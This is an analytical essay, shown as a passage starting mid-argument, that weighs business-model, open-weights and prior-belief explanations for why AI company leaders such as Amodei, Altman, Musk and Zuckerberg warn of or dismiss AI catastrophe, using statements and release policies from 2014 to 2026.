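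These mechanisms don't explain why Amodei asked for a slowdown, because a slowdown would hurt Anthropic's business too. Anthropic must pay for its computers whether or not its models improve. Mowshowitz also reads its prospectus to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On commercial grounds alone, we might expect Amodei to oppose a slowdown almost as firmly as Huang does.

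A believer in the hype hypothesis could reply that Anthropic would not fall behind if its rivals slowed down too, and that a company risks nothing by asking for a slowdown nobody expects to happen. In June, Anthropic proposed suspending frontier development only if no competitor took advantage of the pause. The Star reports that this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon.

### Leaders and followers

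A pause helps the leading company if everybody has to stop, because it keeps its lead and goes on selling the best model. If only the most advanced developers stop, the companies behind them catch up. Huxiu assumes this narrower pause when it claims that a slowdown suits xAI because xAI is behind. Amodei's proposal in September, which covered leading companies in all democratic countries, was closer to a pause for everybody.

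Each classification of a company as a leader or follower needs a date, because companies' positions change quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead could be fleeting. By November, OpenAI had regained momentum with new models and large price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly growth had fallen from more than 140% to about 47%.

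These changes let us compare what the same company said in each position. In 2023, when OpenAI had the best-known and most capable models, it called for an international authority that could limit the "rate of growth in AI capability". In June 2026, when it was behind Anthropic by some measures, it suggested a multilateral body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Anthropic proposed a conditional suspension in June, when it was ahead, and a slowdown in September, when OpenAI was catching up. Neither company's stance seems to have depended much on its place in the race, although each could have had different motives at different times.

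The evidence on Musk is more mixed. Huxiu points out that when he endorsed Amodei's essay, xAI had just finished the long first stage of training Grok 4.8 (pretraining) and was moving straight to the next. Musk also proposed that leading companies, including xAI, test one another's models before release, which Huxiu interprets as a way to slow the leaders down.

But the same commentary reports that in May, Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives phoned Trump to oppose an order requiring a 90-day government safety review of frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute. If Musk mainly wanted to hold back the leading AI companies, he should have welcomed the order, unless he thought the delay would hurt xAI just as much.

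Musk's xAI also profits from the leader's growth. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) mentions a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. A pause might help Grok compete with Claude, but it could also reduce Anthropic's demand for xAI's computing, so "follower" is too simple a label for xAI.

### Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere

If selling models gives a company a reason to warn, the same reason should apply to Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Both sell mainly to businesses, depend on outside investors and have no large older business to protect. Comparing them with Anthropic therefore holds the main product constant, but the companies still differ in many other ways, including their size, their country, how advanced their models are, whether they publish weights and what their founders believed.

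Neither company's chief executive has warned of catastrophe as Amodei has. Cohere's Aidan Gomez told The Guardian in October 2023 that existential risk deserved study but could distract politicians from more immediate harms. Under the coding rules, that is closer to calling the risk manageable than to warning of it. Mistral's Arthur Mensch told The New York Times in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he did not believe in AGI. His remark is about whether AGI will arrive, so a coder would need another statement to determine his view of misuse.

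The explanation fails most clearly here. Its defenders could reply that Mistral's and Cohere's customers want reasonably cheap models that they can adapt and control, and a company can sell those without persuading anyone that superintelligence is coming. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI are selling their attempt to build the most capable system in the world, so only they need people to believe that AI could become enormously powerful.

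The reply is plausible, but it changes the explanation, which now depends less on a company's product than on its ambition. The founders chose that ambition, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start a company to build it. They are probably also more likely to fear it. Once "business model" includes the pursuit of AGI, it no longer describes only how a company earns money, and it is hard to separate from the founders' beliefs.

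### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are a closer pair. Both are American labs that keep their best models closed, and both spent 2026 raising money and planning to sell shares. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI to start the company. The two labs differ in their customers, finances and how strongly they market themselves as safe. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, while Anthropic's was $567 million.

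If the business model explanation is right, OpenAI and Anthropic should both warn of catastrophe. From 2023 to 2025 both did, if Altman's signature on the extinction statement counts as much of a warning as Amodei's estimate of the odds. In June 2026 both companies were focused on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI predicted that it would arrive by March 2028 and treated it as a goal. Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain, and spoke more openly about "loss of control". The less alarmed company made the bolder forecast, which is another sign that companies decide separately whether to promise power and whether to warn of danger.

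OpenAI and Anthropic had disagreed about AI's effect on jobs a month earlier. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican conference on AI ethics that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. The same week, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* described the two labs as "trading in hype and doom". In June, Amodei was still predicting that AI could cause 10% to 20% unemployment along with very fast economic growth.

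The two companies' customers may explain this split. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and an employer might pay a lot for software that does office work. OpenAI earns half of its revenue from consumers, many of whom want to keep their jobs. If that is why Altman reassures people, he should become more pessimistic about jobs as OpenAI sells more to employers. That shift has begun, since OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled between the second and third quarters, so a tester could record the prediction now.

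Under the coding rules, none of this belongs in the catastrophe column. The same applies to Amodei's statement in a June interview with Bloomberg that "no doom is coming", because he was defending his forecasts about jobs. A coder who read it as a statement about extinction would wrongly classify the industry's most prominent warner as someone who dismisses the danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly appeared to swap positions on safety. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared two model releases at the start of September. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic promised fewer interruptions, including 85% fewer on medical and biological questions. Ten days later, Amodei published his call for a slowdown.

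Anthropic was closer to selling shares, so its friendlier tone makes commercial sense. That tone also counts against the idea that seeming dangerous helps sell models, because a company that believed this would have had little reason to advertise that its safeguards had become less intrusive. A defender of the hype hypothesis could answer that the release was for customers and the essay was for investors or lawmakers. That is possible, but it replaces the advertising version of the hypothesis with a different one.

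### Anthropic and the companies that own part of it

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they gain when its value rises. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a quarterly report in which Amazon recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone rose to about $121.3 billion. That is nearly four times what Google's whole cloud business earned in the third quarter.

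If catastrophe warnings make Anthropic more valuable, its large shareholders Amazon and Google have a reason to repeat them. Their chief executives, Andy Jassy and Sundar Pichai, did not do so from 2023 to 2025, although Pichai came close. All three companies have a roughly similar interest in raising Anthropic's value, but they differ in many other ways. For example, Google's Gemini competes with Claude, and Amazon and Google both have older businesses to protect.

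Jassy's and Pichai's reticence is only weak evidence against the hype hypothesis. They could leave the warning to Amodei and still profit from it, and a real slowdown could reduce their companies' sales of computing. Their example does show that a company can own part of a lab without its chief executive talking like the lab's.

Hassabis signed the extinction statement and Pichai did not, which is a better-controlled comparison because both depend on the same company's revenue. At Microsoft, Scott signed and Nadella did not. Business model can't explain either difference. It may be that a chief executive has to protect the whole company while the head of a laboratory can speak more freely, but that explanation is based on people's jobs within a company rather than its business model.

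### What two similar essays can show

*The Compulsory Imaginary*, which Emilio Barkett of Columbia University published in February 2026, argues that a company's position shapes what its leader says. Barkett closely read two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age", of about 1,000 words, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long. Despite their different styles, Barkett found the same four moves in both:

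- Each author disclaims the role of a prophet or hype merchant and then makes sweeping predictions. Amodei says he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts doubled human lifespans.
- Each presents powerful AI as the next step in history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age".
- Each concedes a risk and quickly returns to optimism. Altman says the story won't be entirely positive, but the upside is "so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to navigate the risks.
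- Each makes his company seem necessary without advertising it. Neither essay discusses revenue, competitors or obligations to investors.

Barkett reasons that competitors normally want to sound different, so a deep similarity between them probably comes partly from the position they share. Barkett doesn't rule out imitation or common market pressures, and claims only that personality and deliberate strategy can't explain everything.

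Even that claim needs a comparison that the study lacks. Suppose leaders of stand-alone labs use all four moves in every such essay, and other technology executives use them in 80% of theirs. Finding the moves in two essays would then favour the shared-position explanation by only (1/0.8)², or about 1.6 to 1. If other executives used them in 20% of their essays, the ratio would be 25 to 1. These percentages are invented to show that the strength of the evidence depends on how often other executives use the moves, and Barkett did not analyse their essays.

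The paper says it has no comparable negative case, because no other company combined a focus on safety, frontier models, a public role in policy and claims about civilisation's future. That description already includes much of what the companies say about themselves, so it can't show that their business model made them say it. The two essays also aren't independent, because Amodei used to be OpenAI's vice-president of research and published his essay within weeks of Altman's.

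Both essays are also optimistic, so the study is about how leaders promote AI's benefits and provides little evidence on why some warn of catastrophe. Barkett recommends extending the comparison to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Adding Mistral and Nvidia would be even more useful for this test, with the passages coded by people who don't know who wrote them. If Zuckerberg and Huang make the same four moves, those moves are probably just how technology executives write about the future.

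### How well business model sorts the companies

The business model explanation at first appears to fit chief executives' statements from 2023 to 2025. It correctly predicts warnings from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and none from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It also predicts a warning from Mistral, which gave none, so it is right about eight of the nine companies.

The score falls to four out of nine under the stricter prediction that diversified technology companies and chipmakers would dismiss catastrophe, because only one of their five chief executives, Huang, clearly did. Business model predicts who won't warn of catastrophe much better than it predicts who will dismiss it.

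The business model explanation's three successes among the labs may also count as little more than one, because the three companies that warn share a lineage. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI, Anthropic's founders came from there, and Musk later founded xAI. The leaders of Mistral and Cohere, which are outside that lineage, don't warn. By July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) was reporting that rival labs increasingly shared Anthropic's concern about AI's pace. But if those rivals are mainly OpenAI and xAI, their agreement adds little evidence that selling models makes people warn of catastrophe.

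Unlike Anthropic, Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, a commercial choice that doesn't show in its revenue.

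## Testing the open-weights explanation

A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them later, so it has to be confident beforehand that no use of the model will be very harmful. That gives such companies a reason to say that models aren't dangerous.

Closed developers have the opposite incentive. A free model nearly as good as Claude takes customers from Anthropic, and a law against publishing the most capable weights would remove that competitor. Anthropic would therefore benefit if lawmakers thought publishing such weights was reckless. One merit of the open-weights explanation is that it allows for self-interest on both sides.

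### Who gains from openness

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) noted in *Open (For Business)* that many of the large technology companies that open-source AI was supposed to threaten were the loudest in lobbying to exempt it from AI regulation. They concluded that it doesn't threaten those companies much. Only a few companies have the computing power to train a large model from scratch or run one for many users, so even independent projects usually rent computers from them. A company that publishes a model also gets free work from outside developers and influence over the standards they build on.

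Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future made a similar point about Meta in August 2026. Lane supports open-source AI but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

Widder and colleagues also explain why Microsoft gains both when GitHub defends open-source AI and when OpenAI argues against opening the most powerful models. In the passage that a reader of Obsolete quoted, they write that GitHub's business depends on open-source development, which also supplies training data for Microsoft products such as Copilot. In making its argument, OpenAI advertises the power of its own models, and Microsoft also benefits from the computing advantage that lets OpenAI set the threshold for openness.

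In September 2026, Nadella still saw advantages in both open and closed models. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权* (林, 2026), a Chinese report on a podcast interview, reports that he compared closed models to Windows and open ones to Linux, and welcomed the competition between them. He argued that companies that build applications couldn't survive if model makers took all the profit. He also treated agents that hack into systems as a serious bug that engineers should stop and fix. Microsoft sells applications and rents out the computers that run other companies' models. Having customers on both sides gives it an obvious reason to take a moderate position.

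Anthropic and Nvidia argued publicly about openness in the summer of 2025. On a podcast on 30 July, Amodei called open source a "red herring". According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), his reason was that large language models are too opaque for the idea of open-source development to apply to them. Nvidia replied that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic.

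Amodei's argument is convenient for a company that keeps its weights closed, but it isn't quite what the open-weights explanation predicts. Someone trying to frighten lawmakers about competitors' releases would call them dangerous, rather than say that the label is misleading. (In the same interview he said he got very angry when people called him a doomer who "wants to slow things down". A little over a year later he asked for a slowdown.)

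Nvidia has a commercial reason to favor open weights, because a business that downloads a model needs chips to run it. But Nvidia would also lose chip sales if AI development slowed. Its chip business therefore explains Huang's dismissals of catastrophe just as well as its release policy does, so his dismissals don't favor either explanation.

### Coding a company by its strongest model

Most large developers have published the weights of at least one model, so whether a company has ever done so is a weak test. A better test is whether anyone can download the strongest model the company offers, because that is usually the model whose dangers a company that publishes weights has most reason to deny.

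Coders should also ignore the label "open source". Widder and colleagues point out that Meta used it for Llama 2 even though the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, said the model didn't qualify. Licences and access to training data matter for other purposes, but this explanation depends on whether a company can recall the weights.

The table covers 2025 because the executives' statements compared earlier date from 2023 to 2025. It also shows Meta's position in 2026. Release policies can change within months, so anyone who repeats the test with later statements has to classify the policies again.

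| Company | Strongest model | Weights the company published | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | None | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | gpt-oss, two smaller models | Closed |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Grok 2.5, an older model | Closed |
| Google | Gemini | Gemma, a family of smaller models | Closed |
| Amazon | Nova | None of the Nova models | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, from September | Smaller Qwen3 models | Closed from September |
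| Mistral | Medium 3, then Large 3 | Large 3, in December | Closed, then open from December |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Nemotron | Open |
| DeepSeek | R1 and later versions of V3 | The same models | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 | Open |
| Meta in 2025 | Llama 4 | Llama 4 | Open |
| Meta from April 2026 | Muse Spark, then Muse Wonder | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |

*Unbundling AI Openness* describes DeepSeek's open model R1 as performing about as well as proprietary systems at a much lower cost. DeepSeek and Moonshot would be valuable additions to the test, but a tester would first need to find and classify their leaders' statements about catastrophe.

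### Companies that don't fit

This test uses the same nine companies as the test of the business model explanation. Six count as closed based on their 2025 releases, including Microsoft, which mostly sells OpenAI's models. Three of those six (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) have chief executives who warn of catastrophe. The remaining three of the nine, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral, had all published the weights of their best models by the end of 2025, and none of their chief executives warns of catastrophe.

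This pattern seems to support the open-weights explanation, but it could easily be due to chance. Of the 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine, 20 include only closed ones. If release policy had nothing to do with warnings, all three warnings would still come from closed companies about 24% of the time.

Even this weak pattern disappears if we classify each company by its policy on the date of its leader's statement. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in April 2024 that he did not believe in AGI. Chatham House notes that Mistral started as an open-source lab in mid-2023 but decided in early 2024 not to release its latest model, Mistral Large, openly. Mistral's best model was therefore closed when Mensch spoke.

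xAI's position was the reverse. In March 2024, the month of Musk's 10% to 20% estimate, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, then its main model. With Mistral counted as closed and xAI as open, two of the six closed companies warn and so does one of the three open ones. That is a third of each group.

These groups are too small to prove that release policy has no effect. Musk also had a separate reason to publish Grok-1: he had just sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding commitment to openness. Still, his case is some evidence against the open-weights explanation, because what he said about AI risk stayed much the same even when xAI later kept its newest models closed and published only older ones.

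OpenAI also warned of catastrophe, then published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, two days before it released the stronger GPT-5. Beforehand, it trained the larger gpt-oss model on biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. This behavior fits a company that thinks only very capable models are dangerous, but it also fits one that wants to attract developers without giving away its best product. Either way, it is hard for OpenAI to tell lawmakers that publishing weights is always reckless, because it has published them itself.

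Google, Microsoft and Amazon present the opposite problem, because they keep their best models closed but their chief executives don't warn of catastrophe. This may be because the companies have other businesses to protect, but that would be the business model explanation rather than the open-weights one.

In September 2026, Martindale contrasted frontier developers with open-weights advocates. This contrast describes what companies advocate better than what they release. Zuckerberg was one of the best-known advocates of open weights, but by then his company's best model had been closed for five months.

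### Meta closes its best models

Meta is the most useful case because it changed its release policy while keeping the same chief executive and the same main business. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". In his July 2025 letter for Meta, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, saw a change of tone in the letter.

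By then Meta was rebuilding its AI work. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI and put Scale's Alexandr Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights closed. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), this was a clean break from the Llama models, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models. Press reports that week said Meta would release closed versions first for safety and competitive reasons.

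Meta partly returned to open weights in August. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reports that Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2. But *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights.

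On 12 October Meta introduced its "most capable models" (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), which developers could use only through Meta's own services. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the promised version 1.2. Under the strongest-model rule, Meta therefore counts as closed from April 2026 onward, even though it has published weaker models since then.

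If Meta had played down the danger because it published its weights, it should have started warning people, or at least reassured them less, after it closed them. It did neither, and in July it launched a paid campaign promoting its optimistic vision of AI. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) quotes an ad that said "Call us optimists, call us dreamers".

Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August, that he was surprised so many AI developers' discussions were "so filled with doom". He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discussed. In September, he rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Forlini called him an "AI accelerationist" in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026), the day after Muse Wonder came out.

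The August essay does not dismiss existential risk, though. It has a section on the subject, which Zuckerberg describes as the concern that AI could gain enough control to put "humanity in peril". He also describes how a self-improving system with a small share of the world's computing power could become more powerful than everyone else combined. The essay is much more specific than his April 2024 remark that the next year's models posed no existential risk.

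Zuckerberg proposes a balance of power in which billions of people have AI agents that serve their own goals and check one another, and most of the world's computing power goes to those people rather than to AI that improves itself. If a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour, he wants the labs to "coordinate and adjust". But he argues that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead. Under the coding rules, the essay counts as calling the risk manageable, the same code as in 2024.

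Coders who use the most extreme statement from anyone senior at Meta might get a different result. LeCun made the company's bluntest dismissals, and he has since left to run his own company. These coders would find that Meta dismissed the danger less after it closed its models, and they might attribute the change to the new release policy instead of to LeCun's departure.

Defenders of the open-weights explanation have some good replies. Meta promised more open models on the day it closed Muse Spark's weights, and a company that plans to publish weights still needs lawmakers to allow that. Closing the weights also removes a reason to dismiss the danger without giving anyone a reason to believe in it.

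Some invented numbers illustrate how much these replies matter. Suppose Zuckerberg had a 60% chance of sounding more alarmed within six months of the closure if the open-weights explanation is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. His unchanged tone is then evidence against the explanation, because it was twice as likely if the explanation is false (80%) as if it is true (40%). If Meta's plans to publish again lower the 60% to 40%, the evidence is weaker, because his unchanged tone was only about 1.3 times as likely if the explanation is false (80% against 60%).

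Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open in October is further evidence against the explanation. A company that publishes an unusually capable model has a strong incentive to deny that open weights add any danger. Yet *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledges that open weights "carry their own considerations", and gives this as the reason for the model's extra safety training. The wording is mild, and a company may admit to a small risk to look responsible, but the explanation would predict that Meta would deny the risk altogether.

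Zuckerberg argued for wide distribution of AI both before and after Meta closed its weights. In his August essay, he wrote that the most dangerous scenario for human control would be leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". That is compatible with Meta's own policy, because selling access to a closed model isn't the same as keeping it for yourself, and Meta wants billions of people to use its models. Wide distribution suits a company with billions of users whether or not they can download the models, so Meta's business may explain his message better than its release policy does.

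### Whether belief or closure came first

So far the test has relied on the assumption that a company's release policy affects what its leaders say, but leaders' beliefs could also affect the release policy. A leader who thinks advanced models are dangerous has more reason to keep their weights closed than one who thinks they are harmless. Closed companies would then warn more often even if no leader adjusted a statement to suit the company's strategy.

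Comparing companies at a single moment can't separate these possibilities, because Anthropic would be equally likely under either one to keep its weights closed and warn of catastrophe. A tester needs to know whether the closed weights or the warnings came first, and whether the company closed dangerous models or profitable ones.

OpenAI shows why this is difficult. Chatham House describes openness as part of its original brand, and quotes its admission in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". Altman and Musk had both publicly worried about AI before they helped found OpenAI, so their worry came before the company's move away from openness, but it didn't stop them from promising openness at the start. By 2023 OpenAI's models had become more capable and more valuable, and either change could explain the new policy. Chatham House notes that critics have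 questioned whether such shifts are as much about safety as about protecting companies' market value.

Mistral's decision in 2024 to keep a model's weights closed suggests that commercial reasons can be enough for a company to do so, since its chief executive hadn't been warning of catastrophe. Closed weights therefore aren't a reliable sign that a company's leaders are secretly afraid.

Models with high commercial value and little danger, or the reverse, would provide better evidence. A program that removes background noise from recordings might earn a lot of money without helping anyone build a weapon. A company that closes models only because it fears misuse should be willing to publish that program, while a company protecting its revenue should not. A model that designs viruses might have few customers and still be very dangerous, so the first company should keep it closed and the second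 should be willing to publish it.

The timing of Meta's statements is ambiguous. Zuckerberg wrote about being careful eight months before Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, as we would expect if concern about safety led to the decision. But a company that had already decided to close its models for commercial reasons might also mention safety first to prepare the public. Internal messages from before July 2025 could settle the question if a lawsuit ever makes them public.

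After closing the weights, Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralization. This fits the commercial explanation better. If fear of misuse had persuaded him to close the weights, we would expect him to defend restrictions on powerful models.

Meta's safety tests could provide stronger evidence. Meta says Muse Spark Open met its safety framework's thresholds for release. If Muse Wonder would also meet the thresholds for publishing its weights, and Meta still keeps the weights closed, the dangers those thresholds cover can't be the reason. If Muse Wonder would fail them, safety becomes a more plausible explanation, although Meta would still have a commercial reason not to give away its best model.

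## Testing the explanation from founders' earlier beliefs

Meta's case doesn't settle whether leaders' beliefs shape their companies' strategies or the strategies shape what leaders say. Older statements can help, because several of today's leaders talked about AI risk before they had an AI company to promote. The earlier-beliefs explanation predicts that they still say much the same, so a reader should be able to guess from pre-2020 statements alone which executives warn of catastrophe now.

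### Why an early warning is better evidence

A warning tells us little about a speaker's beliefs if someone without them would have given it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who fear catastrophe say so publicly with probability 0.8, whether or not they gain from it. People who don't fear it give the same warning with probability 0.1 if they have nothing to gain, and 0.5 if it would help their company. Among people with nothing to gain, those who fear catastrophe are then eight times as likely to give the warning as those who don't (0.8/0.1), but among people whose company would benefit, they are only 1.6 times as likely (0.8/0.5).

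The same reasoning applies to dismissals. An executive who expects regulation to hurt the company has a reason to call the danger overblown, so a dismissal is better evidence when the speaker has no company that regulation might hurt.

Lovely wrote in Obsolete that statements the founders of the leading AI companies made a decade ago probably "hew pretty closely to their actual views at the time". That assumption is reasonable, but it is safer for some founders than for others, because early statements weren't always disinterested. Testing the explanation therefore requires recording what each founder owned, ran or was planning when they made the statement.

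### Statements from before 2020

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Interest in AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Shane Legg | Wrote in his doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that preparing for it might avert disaster | None; he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 |
| 2011 | Shane Legg | Called AI his number one risk for the century | DeepMind, which had no product yet |
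| 2014 | Elon Musk | Wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Tesla's driver-assistance software; he had also invested in DeepMind |
| 2014 | Mark Zuckerberg | Invited Musk to a meeting, hoping he would tone down his warnings (second-hand) | Facebook's AI laboratory |
| January 2015 | Demis Hassabis | Signed an open letter asking for research to make AI robust and beneficial | DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier |
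| February 2015 | Sam Altman | Called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran |
| 2016 | Dario Amodei | Co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents in AI systems | A research job at Google |
| 2016 | Mark Zuckerberg | Asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical" | Facebook's AI laboratory |
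| 2018 | Jeff Bezos | Called the idea of an AI overlord that kills us all overhyped | Amazon's cloud business and its Alexa assistant |
| 2019 | Yann LeCun | Argued in *Scientific American* that AI would have no drive to dominate people | Chief AI scientist at Facebook |
| Undated | Larry Page | Called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense" (second-hand, private) | Google |

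Legg has the clearest record. He wrote his thesis two years before DeepMind existed, and he signed the extinction statement in 2023 as one of the company's senior scientists.

Altman gave the fullest argument in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but unlikely to kill everyone in the way that a superhuman machine could. Such a machine might wipe people out without malice, because it was pursuing some other goal and did not care about them, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. In a follow-up post he asked governments to regulate the development of these machines, for instance by allowing work beyond a certain point only on computers cut off from any network. None of this could have advertised a product, because most people in the field thought such machines were many years away.

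Musk also funded research on the risks he warned about. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's survey of the field, reported that he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for this research. At the time, two of the main institutes working on the subject each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

Amodei's early record is thinner than his reputation suggests. His best-known work on safety from before Anthropic is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Concrete Problems* deals with accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and says researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. It does not count as a catastrophe warning under the coding rules. Altman's follow-up post is better evidence that Amodei was already worried, because Altman thanked several people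 there for reading drafts and singled out Amodei. This evidence is still indirect, since a person can help with an essay and disagree with it. It also means that Altman's and Amodei's early views are not fully independent.

The table has no clear statement from Hassabis that predates DeepMind. He signed the 2015 letter five years after founding the company, and the letter's wording was too mild to classify as a warning. Page's views are even harder to use as evidence. If the reports are right, he thought AI might replace humanity and did not much mind, which is neither a warning nor a dismissal.

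That leaves six people with a clear early position. Legg, Musk and Altman were worried, while Zuckerberg, Bezos and LeCun were not. From 2023 to 2025 each was still on the same side as before, though Zuckerberg and Bezos had softened from dismissing the risk to calling it manageable. This supports the earlier-beliefs explanation. But the six are in the table because people remember their quotations, and the explanation can't be used to predict the positions of Nadella, Pichai, Huang, Jassy or Cook until someone finds comparable early statements from them.

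### Altman's plans and Facebook's laboratory

Altman and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015, ten months after Altman's post. If he was already planning the launch in February, the post might have been groundwork for it.

The earliest relevant email is from 25 May. Tom's Hardware quotes Altman telling Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He was only asking this three months after the post, but he could have had the idea earlier. If there is a 50% chance that he had a lab in mind in February, the invented probability that he would have warned without believing it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, halfway between the two figures used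 above. The post is then 2.7 times as probable if he believed the warning as if he didn't, down from eight times. That is still stronger evidence than most statements from 2026 can offer.

Altman's remarks from June 2015 are weaker evidence, because he had already proposed the lab to Musk by then. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he told a conference AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

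An email from later that month is the hardest document to reconcile with taking Altman's warnings at face value. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the email, which Altman sent on 24 June and which became public through Musk's lawsuit against him. It sets out a plan for the lab's mission, its governance and a "regulation letter". Altman advised waiting until the lab was under way, then releasing the letter with a message about having considered, now that they were doing this, what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

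So by the summer of 2015 Altman was timing his public statements about safety to suit the lab's launch. He had already called for regulation in his follow-up post, before any lab existed, so in the email he was choosing when to repeat that demand. Someone who explains the warnings as regulatory capture will see a founder planning to call for rules from inside the industry they would cover. But the email is only evidence that the timing of a statement can be strategic even when the opinion is old.

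The same email says that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In November, according to correspondence that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The public could not read these messages at the time, so they weren't advertising in the usual sense. But they were addressed to Musk, who was rich, famous and known to be afraid of AI, and who went on to give OpenAI about $38 million. Sounding serious about safety was a good way to get his support. Both sides in the later lawsuit also had reasons to publish the emails that suited them.

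The same standard weakens the evidence from Zuckerberg more. Facebook had opened its AI laboratory, under LeCun, in December 2013, so even his earliest known remark came after the company had an interest in the subject. Cade Metz's account of the 2014 meeting gives his motive as worry about what lawmakers would think. He could have had that worry even though Facebook was not selling AI models in 2014 and a research laboratory was a small thing for a company of its size to protect.

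Bezos and LeCun also had AI interests when they made the remarks in the table. This makes the evidence lopsided, because some of the worriers are on record before they could gain from worrying, while all three dismissers spoke when their companies could already gain from dismissal. Zuckerberg may have believed what he said in 2014, but his early statements are weaker evidence of sincere belief than Legg's thesis is.

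### People who changed employer

Another way to separate belief from business interest is to check whether people who move between companies change their statements to suit the new employer. If they don't, belief is the better explanation for what they say.

A person who sounds more worried after changing companies might have become just as worried without moving, because AI has changed enormously since 2015. We can account for this by comparing people who moved with people who stayed at their companies over the same years. Only the difference between the two groups' changes in worry can reasonably be attributed to the move.

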